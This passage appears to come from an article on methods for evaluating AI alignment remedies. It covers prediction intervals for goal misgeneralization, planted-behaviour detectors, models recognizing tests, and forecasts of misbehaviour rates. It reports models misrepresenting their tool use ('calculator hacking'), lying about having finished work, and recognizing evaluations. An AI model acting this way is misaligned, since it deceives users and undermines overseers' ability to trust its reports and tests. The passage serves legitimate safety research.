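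To extend the result to an untested setting, we have to assume that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects in the tested settings. Under that assumption, if the remedy helps in all five tested settings, it also helps in the new one. If it may be harmful in one of them, we can't tell whether it would help or harm in the new one. Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by including settings where they expect the remedy to work worse than in the new setting, such as one with a very noisy reward.

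### Predicting the size

The size of the effect is harder to predict. Suppose the remedy lowers the failure rate by 0.40 on average across five settings, or 40 percentage points. The true effects vary between settings with an estimated standard deviation of 0.15, and the average has a standard error of 0.07. A 95% prediction interval for a new setting is

$$0.40 \pm 3.18\sqrt{0.15^2+0.07^2} \approx 0.40 \pm 0.53,$$

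or from −0.13 to 0.93. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five settings provide only a rough estimate of the variation between them. The remedy clearly helps on average, but in the next setting it could remove nearly all the failures or make them more common.

Adding settings would narrow the interval much more than training more models in the same five, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between settings. With 20 settings and the same variation, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the multiplier 2.10. The interval would then run from 0.08 to 0.72, entirely above zero, which would settle the sign.

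The effect in a frontier model may lie outside even a correctly calculated interval. The formula treats the new setting as another random draw from the population that supplied the first five, but a frontier model is larger than any of the test models and has gone through more stages of training. If the effect shrinks by 0.10 for every tenfold increase in size, for example, we should expect an effect of about 0.10 in a model 1,000 times larger than a typical test model, but the interval would still be centred on 0.40. The error could be larger if models switch abruptly from one goal to another at some size.

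### Checking that the model can pursue the intended goal

A model that can't find the cheese hasn't misgeneralized its goal. Researchers can apply Shah and colleagues' capability test by briefly tuning a copy of the trained model in the kind of situation where it failed.

A better prompt is the cleanest form of tuning because it doesn't change the model's parameters. If the model reaches the cheese when the prompt tells it to, it has the ability. If it still fails, it may have the ability but ignore the prompt, so the next step is fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few distinguishing levels and testing it on new ones. If the copy succeeds in 90% of new levels after training on 50, while an untrained network needs 20,000 to do as well, the copy probably had nearly everything it needed already. If both need thousands of levels, fine-tuning is teaching the ability, and the original failure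 was one of competence.

### Counting how often the goal fails

Most toy experiments changed one feature that the researchers already suspected of causing misgeneralization, such as the position of the coin. Shah and colleagues propose estimating what fraction of the features that stay constant in training cause goal misgeneralization when they change. Their example is an imagined assistant that schedules a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging what she prefers. When the pandemic starts and she asks for a video call, it tries to talk her into going out. The absence of a pandemic was constant in training, as were the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap, clean water.

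To test transfer, researchers would first list as many constant features of the training data as they can, ideally with help from people who don't know which ones the team suspects. They would then pick features from the list at random and build two sets of test cases for each one picked, one with the feature changed and one with it unchanged. They would count a feature as a failure if changing it leads a capable model to coherently pursue some other goal, and they would fix the exact criterion beforehand.

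Suppose researchers sample 40 features and 3 of them cause failures, for an estimated rate of $3/40 = 7.5\%$. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%. With 30 failures among 400 features, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 5% to 11%. Finding no failures in a sample of 40 would be only mildly reassuring, because it would still happen about 5% of the time if the true rate were 7%.

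The rate depends on how the features are listed. "The cheese's position" could be listed as one feature or as two, one for each direction, which would change the count. The rate also treats every feature equally, although some change daily in real use and others rarely change. Two teams could write separate lists for the same training data and compare their rates. If the rates differ widely, they reflect how people write lists more than how the model behaves.

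Counting failures the same way in a game and in a language model would be a much fairer comparison than choosing a striking example from each. However, the count could miss failures that appear only when two features change together.

### Abnormal test models and detectors

Researchers often can't wait for a failure to appear, so they fine-tune a model to have it. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports checks on several public collections of such models and shows that fine-tuning often damages them in unrelated ways. Almost all of the fine-tuned models had less consistent preferences than the originals, and many followed instructions less well. Most still did well on a standard knowledge exam, so researchers who ran only that exam would have missed the damage.

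Some models also leaked their training data. One set had been trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. When Arcadia Alignment gave these models unrelated prompts, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 completions that mentioned either one, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

Commenters disputed how serious the damage was. One developer explained that the team had deliberately trained these models without written reasoning and based its main results on other models. Another commenter noted that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. The amount of damage that matters depends on the experiment, but it is always worth running the same general tests on the original model. Researchers can also fine-tune another copy on harmless data, as Chen and colleagues did. They counted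 a failure as having emerged only if it increased more than it typically did after harmless training.

Leaks can also make a detector look better than it is. Another team reported in the comments that it finds planted behaviours by generating many completions and picking those to which the altered model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. An automated auditor using this tool identified the planted behaviour 73% of the time on average, more often than with any other tool tested. But the team warns that a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would not have such leaks.

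A detector may respond to how researchers made a model rather than to what is wrong with it. Researchers can check by running it on models that received harmless fine-tuning by the same method, and on models that acquired the same failure in a different way. If it flags the harmless models or misses the others, its success won't carry over to cases where the failure arises naturally.

### Tests that models recognize

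Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations based on real ones were much harder to distinguish from real use.

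A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one on its own or behave differently. References to being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases during alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Researchers can check whether signs of a test affect behaviour by running the same task with and without them. If the failure rate changes, a low rate in the artificial version is poor evidence about real use. The remedy needs the same check, since the added training examples may look artificial too.

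### Comparing the result with the prediction

The result for the largest model is best reported as an effect size with an interval, not only as statistically significant or not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for trials in which people work with or without AI. It also recommends a strict threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. By that standard, the invented sign test would show only that the remedy works in at least one of the five settings.

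A result inside the prediction interval isn't necessarily a success either. Almost any result would fall between −0.13 and 0.93, so landing there hardly tests the prediction. Comparing the prediction's error with the baseline's is more informative.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts were fairly good by some measures. Across three releases, their predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the naive baseline was hard to beat.

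Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they reran the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. This removed any error due to older conversations, so the remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Most of the largest errors came from such differences. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. When a toy prediction fails, researchers can likewise make the source match the target in one respect at a time until the error disappears.

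They also tested whether outsiders could make such forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis with more models, found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is imprecise, but the real rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000.

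The predictions were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with AI agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few situations where these failures could occur.

These forecasts had a large advantage over any prediction from a toy environment, because the simulated replies came from the same model that people later used. Only the conversations and the surrounding software differed. With a prediction from the coin game, the network, the training and the task also differ, so we should expect larger errors.
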